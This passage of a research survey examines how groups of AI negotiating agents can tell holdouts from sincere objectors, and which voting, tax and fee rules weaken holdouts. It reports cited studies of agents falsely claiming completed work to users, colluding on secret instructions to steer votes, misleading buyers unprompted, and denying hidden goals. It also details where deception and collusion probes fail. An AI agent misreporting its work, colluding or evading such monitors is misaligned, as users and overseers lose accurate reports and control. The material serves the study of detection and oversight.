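is high for the deceptive messages and low for the honest ones. They then choose a threshold above which the probe raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more deception but also causes more false alarms.

Researchers often summarise a probe's performance as its *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive example scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A probe can have a high AUROC and still miss most deception when false alarms have to be rare.

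*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied agents outside negotiation. The agents carried out tasks such as returning a purchase and then reported to the user, sometimes claiming work they had not done. A probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979, but at a false-alarm rate of 1% it detected only 18.9% of the 37 runs that contained one. It detected 56.8% at a 2% rate and all 37 at 5%. The false-alarm rates are per turn, and runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If errors were independent, a 2% rate would produce at least one false alarm in about 28% of honest runs of that length.

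The probe also read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed the transcripts. The method is therefore usable when an agent's own activations are inaccessible, but it can't detect information the agent had that left no trace in the transcript.

### Following an instruction or making a choice

Tests with several agents expose another weakness. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026), committees of three to eight agents discussed a case for four rounds and then voted for one of two options. Some agents had secret instructions to steer the group towards the option that the evidence did not support. A probe for these colluders, like a probe for holdouts, has to find a hidden motive behind a vote.

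An earlier paper, *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026), had trained probes to separate colluders from honest agents. Since only the colluders had the secret instruction, a probe could succeed by recognising the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman therefore added agents that received the same instruction with a note that they had decided not to follow it. A probe trained by the earlier method could not tell these agents from colluders (AUROC 0.46). Including these agents in the training data raised the AUROC to 1.00, but removing the instruction and the private messages from the model's input lowered it to 0.61.

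They then gave a group of agents identical instructions, let each decide whether to collude, and trained a probe on the decisions. This probe's AUROC was 0.73 when the instruction was not in the text. When the instruction was included, the best version of the probe caught 45% of collusion attempts before the vote at a 1% false-alarm rate.

A probe for holdouts could easily make the same mistake. In Sarker and colleagues' games, a hard bargainer's refusal is sincere when the package is below its threshold and strategic when the package is above it. The instruction to bargain hard is in the prompt in both cases, so a probe that detects the instruction would flag both refusals. Training a probe to tell them apart would require examples of both kinds of refusal from agents with the same instructions.

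Suppose such a probe worked as well as Mohsin and Rahman's best decision probe, and one refusal in ten were strategic. An alarm would raise the probability that C is a holdout from 10% to 83%, but the absence of an alarm would lower it only to 6%. The 83% figure depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. When Mohsin and Rahman moved their instruction-reading probe from code reviews to committee votes without adjusting the threshold, false alarms rose from the intended 1% to 4%. At that rate, an alarm would raise the probability to only 56%.

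### Does a probe work on lies that nobody ordered?

Most training examples for deception detectors come from models instructed to deceive, whereas an agent that holds out on its own initiative has no such instruction. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, trained a probe on instructed deception in Llama-3.1-70B, and it reached an AUROC of 0.918 on deception that the model produced without being asked. But *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports that detectors for two Llama models scored between 0.90 and 1.00 on instructed deception and only between 0.53 and 0.72 on the uninstructed kind. The studies used different tasks, so success in one situation is little guarantee of success in another. Mohsin and Rahman's instruction-reading probe did no better than chance on collusion that emerged without instructions, although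 a classifier that counted words reached 0.89 because those agents colluded openly.

The training labels can also be wrong. In one dataset described in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), models instructed to lie failed to do so in 29% to 41% of cases, depending on their size. Using the instructions as labels would train a probe to classify those honest answers as deceptive.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, report a more encouraging result. They compared two versions of a model that both denied having a certain hidden goal. One had the goal and was lying, and the other did not have it. Their probe caught 94% of the lies at a false-alarm rate of 3%, even though nothing visible in the text distinguished the two. A holdout and a sincere objector who both say that 40 would leave them worse off present a similar problem. (The probe was a small neural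 network, more complex than a linear probe, and the full training set contained about 153,000 transcripts.)

In a negotiation, however, the fallback is usually in the prompt. An auditor with access to the activations can probably also read the prompt and compare C's claim with it directly. A probe would be most useful if the prompt were unavailable or if training had given the agent a motive that the prompt doesn't mention.

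### Lying about a fallback and keeping it private

Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe looks for statements that a model believes to be false, and they do not aim to detect statements that are misleading but true. A holdout may make no false statement at all. If C says that its fallback is 50 when it is 20, it is lying. If it declines to discuss its fallback, it is doing what negotiators ordinarily do. Since a sincere objector may also exaggerate its fallback, lying and holding out can occur separately:

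| C's real fallback | What C says when it refuses 40 | Is C lying? | Is C a holdout? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Its fallback is 50 | Yes | Yes |
| 20 | It will vote for 60 | No | Yes |
| 50 | Its fallback is 58 | Yes | No |
| 50 | It won't discuss its fallback | No | No |

*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), a study of agents trading in a market, scored explicit deception separately from withholding information, which it calls information hoarding. It measured hoarding by how much longer an agent's private message was than its public one. Private messages averaged 83.5 words and public ones 40.

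Zhang and colleagues count an omission as deception only if the agent knows the omitted fact, the fact is important, and the report implies completeness or ought to include it. An agent owes its own user such a report, but it does not normally have to tell A and B its fallback. A detector that ignored this difference would flag sincere objectors along with holdouts. Hiding a failing transmission, as Coffey and colleagues' seller did, also differs from hiding the lowest price a seller would accept, because only the transmission affects what the buyer gets for the money.

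### When the principal is the holdout

All these methods examine the agent, but the figures it works with come from its principal. Suppose C's principal has a fallback worth 20 but writes in the prompt that it is worth 50. The agent refuses 40 because it believes that accepting would leave its principal 10 points worse off. Its reasoning matches its vote, and even a perfect lie detector would find nothing, because the agent believes what it says. The principal is the holdout, even though its agent is objecting in good faith. If A and B raise their offer to 60, they lose as much as they would if the agent were bluffing.

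Research on honesty rightly treats such an agent as honest. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), for example, uses a neutral question to check that a model knows the relevant fact, and scores it for deception only if the model passes. C would fail a check on its principal's real fallback because nobody told it the true figure.

Without falsifying anything, the principal can leave the fallback out of the prompt and tell C to reject any offer below 60. C can then truthfully say that it has no authority to accept 40, like the delegate in Schelling's account of commitment. An auditor who reads the prompt will find a minimum of 60 but won't learn whether the principal needs that much or merely wants it.

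An agent may also hold out when its principal would not. For example, a principal might be happy to accept 40 while its agent refuses it in the hope of 60, without permission to take that risk. The principal could then learn from the prompt and the written reasoning that its agent is holding out. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that bargain for a person, concludes that reaching an agreement does not prove an agent represented its principal faithfully. Refusing an agreement does not prove this either.

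### Proving a mandate

C's principal could try to convince A and B by disclosing C's *mandate*, the terms it has authorised C to accept. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026) proposes signed records that let other organisations verify who made an offer or decision and which version of a proposal an acceptance refers to. A valid decision must also fall within the authority the principal delegated. If C's principal signed a mandate with a minimum of 50 before the talks, C could not later claim a minimum of 58 without contradicting it.

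The signature would show who set the minimum, but not that the principal's fallback is really 50. That would take outside evidence, such as a binding offer of 50 from another buyer. Some fallbacks leave no such evidence. For example, a landowner who values her home above its market price can sign a statement saying so, but a landowner who is bluffing can sign the same statement.

A principal that can prove its real fallback of 50 may still keep it private, because disclosure helps a sincere objector only if the other parties cannot use it to take nearly all of the surplus. In the earlier example, A and B raise their offer to 60 after a quarter of refusals, and the talks have a 20% risk of collapse. If C is a sincere objector, it has a 20% chance of getting 60 and otherwise keeps its fallback of 50, so it expects 52. If C proves its fallback and A and B respond by dividing the gains equally,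 it gets 60. But if they use the proof to make a final offer of 51, C does worse than the 52 it could expect by keeping the figure private.

An agent may also have reasons outside the talks to keep its fallback private. A rival's offer may be confidential, and a competitor could use the figure in a later negotiation. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026), which proposes a format for evidence about agents' authority, treats disclosing too much as a privacy failure but acknowledges that disclosing too little may leave the other side without enough evidence. A refusal to disclose is therefore weak evidence of a bluff. But if most sincere objectors began to disclose their fallbacks, silence would look more suspicious, and those with good reasons for privacy would come under pressure to disclose theirs too.

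Technical safeguards could make disclosure less risky. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) describes negotiations inside a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a computer that can give outsiders evidence that it is secure. If the talks fail, the environment erases the messages. If they succeed, it releases the agreed terms and the confidential details together. This would make it harder to use knowledge of C's fallback elsewhere, but would not stop A and B from using it during the talks.

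C could reveal less by proving only that its fallback is above 40, which would show that refusing 40 was sincere. But A and B could ask for a similar proof after each new offer, and six well-chosen questions can identify any whole number from 41 to 80. A platform that offered such proofs would have to limit how many a party can demand, or C would end up disclosing its exact fallback.

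## Which rules weaken holdouts, and what do they cost sincere objectors?

A group that can't tell why C refuses can still choose rules that make holding out less profitable. But these rules apply to every refusal, so they may also hurt a sincere objector.

### Requiring fewer votes

In the 1960s, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described the choice of a voting rule as a trade-off between two costs. *External costs* are the harm a person expects from decisions others make against her will. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they explain that these costs fall to zero under unanimity, because nobody willingly accepts a harm she can block. *Decision costs* are the time and effort a group spends reaching agreement, and they tend to rise with the number of votes required. Buchanan and Tullock point out in *The Costs of Decision-Making* that dictatorship would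 be the best rule if only decision costs mattered, and they argue in *The Rule of Unanimity* that a rational person would always support unanimity if those costs were negligible.

Decision costs include the deals that a group delays or loses because someone holds out, as well as the time and money spent negotiating. AI agents exchange messages quickly and cheaply, but this doesn't remove the losses from holdouts, so it favours unanimity less than it might seem to.

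The 120-point example shows how large the two costs can be. C's fallback is 50 in one case out of three and 20 otherwise, and each refusal carries a 20% risk that the talks collapse. A deal would create an average surplus of 50 points, but under unanimity the three parties realise only 38 in the equilibrium worked out earlier, so the decision cost is 12. Under the all-but-one rule, A and B lose no time, because they can pass a deal without C and take 60 each. This leaves a sincere C 50 points worse off than with no deal, and a C with a fallback of 20 ends up 20 worse off.

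| Rule | Average gain of A and B together | Average gain of C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | +24 | +14 | +38 |
| All-but-one | +80 | −30 | +50 |

Someone choosing the rule before knowing whether she would be A, B or C might prefer all-but-one, because the average gain per party is higher. That argument is weaker if the same party is always outvoted, like an environmental group among developers, because later gains never offset its losses.

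The total isn't always higher, either. If C's fallback is 90, no deal can benefit everyone. A and B still gain 40 each by passing a deal, but C loses 90, so the total falls by 10. Ali's majority-rule games with language-model agents produced deals that harmed one group in this way. Miettinen and Vanberg prove that the all-but-one rule removes delay, but they count only decision costs.

If a deal can pass despite one no vote, a lone spoiler can't block it, no matter how much an outsider has promised the spoiler. But if the spoiler is certain to vote no, all the other parties must agree for the deal to pass. In Sarker and colleagues' games, many deals failed because a hard bargainer refused alongside the spoiler.

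Governments face the same choice. Miettinen and Vanberg cite the European Commission's 2019 complaint that unanimity had blocked key proposals on growth and taxation for years. They also mention Turkey's public resistance to Finland and Sweden joining NATO, which observers saw as an attempt to win concessions from other members.

However, a unanimity condition can sometimes prevent holdouts. Suppose a struggling firm owes 10 to each of ten lenders, who would each get 6 if it went bankrupt. The firm offers to settle for 8 each. If nine accept and the firm survives, the tenth can still demand its full 10, so each lender would like to be the one that refuses. If the offer lapses unless all ten accept, a lender that refuses gets 6 instead of 8 and has a reason to agree. *A General Theory of Holdouts* (Yu, 2025) finds that such a condition can solve the problem if the proposer can commit to calling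 off the deal when anyone refuses. Without that commitment, the firm might prefer to go ahead with nine lenders, and a lender that expects this has a reason to refuse. Unlike C, which profits because the deal needs its consent, these holdouts profit from a deal that can go ahead without them.

### When the project needs what the refuser owns

Outvoting C is useful only if A and B can carry out the project without C. If C owns a plot in the middle of the site, an essential patent, or the only copy of a database, A and B need to find a substitute, force C to transfer it, or offer a price that C will accept.

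How well substitutes work depends on what they replace. Kominers and Weyl, in *Holdout in the Assembly of Complements*, compare several cases in which each owner agrees to sell with the same probability. With a probability of 50%, their formulas give these results:

- A buyer needs ten different parts, and ten owners compete to supply each one. The buyer obtains all ten parts 99% of the time.
- A buyer can choose among ten sites, but each site has ten owners who must all agree. The buyer obtains a complete site only 1% of the time.
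- A buyer can use any ten of 19 radio frequencies. The buyer succeeds half the time, and 97% of the time if each owner agrees with a probability of 70%.

The first two buyers both deal with 100 owners, but the second loses a whole site if one owner refuses. An AI agent that assembles contracts would therefore benefit more from a second supplier for each input than from a second complete set of partners in which everyone is indispensable. Substitutes also do relatively little harm to a sincere objector, who may lose the chance of a better offer but keeps what she owns.

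Forced transfer is harsher. In Winn and McCarter's model of eminent domain, a court sets the price and each side spends money to influence it. Suppose the market price of a plot is $100,000 and the court may set a price $10,000 higher or lower. In equilibrium, each side spends $5,000 on the case, leaving the owner with $95,000 on average. A buyer who foresees this offers her $95,000. If the land is worth $140,000 to her, she loses $45,000 if she accepts and an average of $45,000 if she goes to court.

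Real cases can be more wasteful than the model. Winn and McCarter report that the city of Modesto, California, spent $180,000 on legal fees to obtain a strip of land for $120,000. In New London, Connecticut, seven families lost their homes to a private development after the Supreme Court upheld the transfer in 2005. The developers never raised the money, and the land was still empty in 2014.

Kominers and Weyl add that private buyers may know more than the authorities about what land is worth to its owners. Buyers who can force a sale may then choose the projects that harm owners most.

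### Why asking each party for its price fails

Compensation would protect a sincere objector if the group knew how much the objector needed. The group can't rely on asking, because if C receives whatever it claims to need, a C with a fallback of 20 has a reason to claim 50. When a deal requires several owners to sell, an owner who names a higher price keeps the whole increase if the deal succeeds, while the others bear most of the loss if it fails. Kominers and Weyl cite a proof by Theodore Bergstrom that when every owner names her own price, the chance of assembling the whole falls towards zero as the number of owners grows.

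A buyer can remove the temptation to exaggerate by making each owner a single final offer, which exaggeration can't raise. But sincere refusals can still block a deal that needs every owner's consent. Kominers and Weyl calculate that if 100 owners each have a 95% chance of accepting, the chance that all of them accept is below 1%.

Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved that a cleverer scheme can't solve the problem in large groups. Their result applies under these conditions:

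- The parties face a yes-or-no decision, and all of them must agree.
- Each party knows privately what a yes is worth to it, which may be a negative amount.
- The values are independent, so one party's value reveals nothing about another's.
- Any payments come from the parties themselves, without an outside subsidy.

As the number of parties grows, the probability that they agree on a worthwhile project goes to zero. Mailath and Postlewaite give an example in which this happens even though everybody knows the project is worthwhile.

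Suppose, for example, that many owners each value their plot at either 20 or 50, with equal probability, and that the project is worth 40 per plot. The average plot is worth 35 to its owner, so in a large group the project is almost certainly worthwhile. But an owner who values her plot at 20 can claim 50, and in a large group that claim will hardly ever change the decision. To make honesty worthwhile, a scheme has to pay her nearly 50 too. It would therefore need almost 50 per plot, but only 40 is available.

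Small groups fare better than large ones. *Can Communication Solve the Holdout Problem While Preserving Property Rights* (Schäfer, 2017) cites a theorem by Urs Schweizer that covers groups of any size. If values are private and it is uncertain whether the project is worthwhile, no voluntary, self-financing scheme always produces the efficient decision. This implies some loss, but not that nearly every project fails. Most experiments use groups of three to six agents, so this weaker result is the relevant one for them.

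The stronger result also depends on the total cost rising with the number of participants, as it does when each owner needs compensation. If the total cost stays fixed as more people join, voluntary schemes can come close to the efficient outcome.

Neither result relies on human psychology, so both apply to software agents that pursue their own payoffs and keep their fallbacks private. A group has to find a subsidy, accept that some worthwhile deals will fail, make the parties' values verifiable, or stop requiring every party's consent.

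### A design without individual vetoes

In *Concordance among Holdouts*, Kominers and Weyl (2010) chose the last of these. The simplest version of their land-assembly scheme works as follows:

1. An authority fixes each owner's share of the price in advance, for example from official property assessments.
2. The buyer makes one offer for the whole site.
3. Each owner reports what her own plot is worth to her.
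4. The sale goes through if the offer is at least as high as the sum of the reports. Each owner then gets her fixed share of the offer, whatever she reported.
5. An owner whose report changes the decision pays a tax equal to the harm this does to the other owners.

If *o* is the offer, s_i the share of owner *i*, and r_j the report of each other owner *j*, the tax is

|(1 − s_i)o − Σ_{j≠i} r_j|

which is the difference between what the other owners would receive from a sale and what they say their plots are worth.

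Suppose a buyer offers 120 for a site that A, B and C own in equal shares. A and B value their plots at 20 each. A sale would pay them 80 in total, a gain of 40, so C must pay a tax of 40 if its report prevents the sale.

| C's payoff without a sale | Sum of honest reports | Decision | What C ends up with | If C's report had reversed the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | Sale | 40 | −20 |
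| 50 | 90 | Sale | 40 | 10 |
| 90 | 130 | No sale | 50, after tax | 40 |
| 150, including a bribe of 130 | 190 | No sale | 110, after tax | 40 |

In every row, C does best by reporting its value honestly. A C with a value of 20 can't raise its payment by exaggerating, because its share is fixed, so it gains nothing by holding out.

This costs the sincere objector money. If C's value is 50, it must sell for 40 and loses 10. If C's value is 90, it is right that the sale would destroy value, but it must pay a tax of 40 to stop it. The tax money also leaves the group. Kominers and Weyl's scheme returns some of it when doing so wouldn't distort the reports, but with equal shares it returns nothing.

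The scheme does not stop the spoiler either, because it counts the outsider's bribe as part of the land's value to C. But it makes the spoiler pay for the harm it causes, so the outsider has to offer a larger bribe.

How much a sincere objector loses depends on the fixed shares. If they were proportional to the owners' true values of 20, 20 and 50, C would receive about 67 of the 120, and A and B about 27 each, so everyone would gain. But the authority would need to know that C's plot was unusually valuable to its owner, and there may be no record of that if the reason is personal. In the 2011 version, Kominers and Weyl describe the guarantee as compensation at least equal to the best estimate of an owner's value that can be made from other people's information.

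The scheme thus avoids Mailath and Postlewaite's result by relaxing voluntary participation. The owners keep a collective veto, since they need not sell for less than the total they report, but no single owner can refuse without paying. Kominers and Weyl show that, in return, the scheme approaches full efficiency as the number of owners grows, provided that no owner's share is too large and that the owners' values, relative to their shares, vary independently.

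They also acknowledge a weakness that would matter for AI agents. Suppose C's principal enters two agents, each with half of C's share, and both report a value of 100. Either report is high enough to prevent the sale without the other, so removing one would not change the decision. Neither agent therefore pays tax, and C blocks the sale without paying anything. A company can create a second software agent much more easily than a landowner can divide a plot, so a platform that used this scheme would have to check which principal each agent represents.

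### Charging for a refusal

A simpler rule would charge a fee for every no vote. Suppose A and B respond to a refusal by raising their offer from 40 to 60, but there is a 10% chance that the talks collapse first. If C's fallback is 20, it expects 56 from refusing, so any fee above 16 deters it. If C's fallback is 50 and the fee is 17, it still refuses 40, because it expects 59 − 17 = 42, but that is less than the 50 it would have had without the talks.

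The fee separates holdouts from sincere objectors by charging the sincere objector more than it can expect to gain from the deal. Refunding the fee when the talks succeed would spare the objector most of this cost, but a holdout would get the refund too and would go back to refusing. The fee would be very small relative to the 150 that the spoiler has at stake.

In *Land assembly with taxes*, DeSantis, McCarter and Winn (2018) tested a charge of this kind on people. When a landowner rejected an offer, the offer became the new taxable value of her land. For example, an owner who turned down $150,000 for land assessed at $100,000 would pay tax on $150,000 from then on. Sellers held out just as often, but for smaller amounts, and the rate of successful assembly rose by almost 60%. The gains from trade rose by 22.1%, which was not statistically significant. An owner who sincerely values her land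 at $160,000 would also pay the higher tax for rejecting the $150,000 offer.

A tax on self-declared prices discourages exaggeration because an owner who declares too high a price pays more tax. An owner who declares too low a price may have to sell at that price. *Laboratory Experiments of Land Assembly Without Eminent Domain* (DeSantis, McCarter and Winn, 2022) reports that two schemes of this kind increased both successful assembly and the gains from trade, but the effects were either statistically insignificant or temporary. The large improvements from self-assessment described earlier are therefore weaker evidence than they seem.

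An owner who honestly values her property highly is better protected under this tax than under a forced sale, but she has to pay for that protection every year.

### Deadlines

A party gains from holding out only if a better offer may follow, so a group could discourage it by making its first offer final. Ali's language-model voters accepted every final offer that benefited all three groups, but Ali did not test whether the voters would have held out if they had expected another round.

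In the 120-point example with one sincere C in three, A and B would make a final offer of 40, since most Cs would accept it. The parties then gain 40 points on average, compared with 38 when a second offer may follow. The improvement is small because sincere objectors still refuse, and they also lose the chance of a higher offer, which was worth 2 points to them. But in Cadigan and colleagues' land experiments, a single bargaining period did worse than several.

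A deadline helps a spoiler, which only has to keep the talks going until time runs out. The deadline must also be believable. If A and B would come back the next day with 60, C has the same reason to refuse as before.

### Requiring a counter-offer

A group could also accept a refusal only if the refusing party proposes a package that it would vote for and that would leave the others better off than no deal. This would stop a party from blocking every proposal without saying what it wants. A holdout could still ask for 60, and the rule might even help it. According to Winn and McCarter, sellers' requests in earlier land experiments tended to raise the price they were offered, even when not binding.

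The rule is useful against a spoiler only if the counter-offer is binding. A spoiler that asks for 60 would then have to accept 60. The spoiler could instead ask for 79, which leaves A and B a total of 41, one point more than their combined fallbacks, and hope that they refuse out of irritation.

The rule is hardest on a sincere objector with a fallback of 90. Its objection is sound, but it can't make a counter-offer. If the group ignored the objection, it could adopt a deal that destroys value. If parties that say no deal is possible were exempt, spoilers could claim the exemption just as easily.

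Two experiments with language-model agents suggest that a counter-offer might have little effect by itself, though the experiments used different rules. In Ali's experiment, proposers usually passed over a workable request, but they did better when they saw how many groups each plan would benefit. In Cosentino and colleagues' experiment, making agents state the trade behind each offer did not improve the contracts.

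### Relying on reluctance to lie

People often dislike lying even when it pays. Schäfer tested whether this could weaken holdouts without taking away anyone's veto.

In the experiment, two people decided on a political reform worth 100 points. Each had a private cost of 0 or 80, with a 20% chance of 80, and either person could claim a cost of 80. If both claimed 0, the reform went ahead and each received 50. If only one claimed 80, that person received 80 and the other 20. If both claimed 80, there was no reform. A person with no cost who expected an honest partner would get 64 on average by claiming 80, compared with 44 by telling the truth. In the symmetric equilibrium, purely self-interested people with no cost would claim 80 half the time.

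Everyone played two versions with the same payoffs. In the first, participants chose whether to demand compensation. In the second, they had a new partner and chose which message that partner would see afterwards, either "I have no costs from the reform" or a statement that it cost them 80. Before each version, participants read a short personal introduction from their partner, which Schäfer used to make the partner seem less like a stranger.

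Of the 66 participants with no cost, 38 were truthful in the first version and 51 in the second. The groups captured 77% of the available surplus in the first version and 93% in the second. Because the message version always came second, practice or second thoughts may explain part of the rise. All of Schäfer's groups also had introductions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect requires people to know something about each other.

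This remedy seems to burden sincere objectors less than the others do. Someone with a real cost of 80 can tell the truth and receive full compensation if the reform passes. But some of the 18 participants in that position claimed to have no cost, which could only reduce their payoff. Schäfer suggests that they may have wanted to look honest, since a claim of high costs can sound like a lie. Fewer did this in the message version. A spoiler would also have to lie to hide its motive, but it may have much more to gain from lying.

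We have little reason to assume that the effect carries over to language-model agents. Some mislead without being told to, including the sellers in *Used Car Salesbots?* and the high-demand buyers in Liang and Xu's negotiations. Even if a model never lied, its principal could still hold out by giving it a false fallback.

Researchers could test the model's part of this directly by giving agents Schäfer's two versions with the true cost in the prompt. The payoffs are the same, so any difference in behavior would come from the wording. Separate copies of a model could play each version with no memory of the other, which would remove the order effects that Schäfer could not avoid with people.
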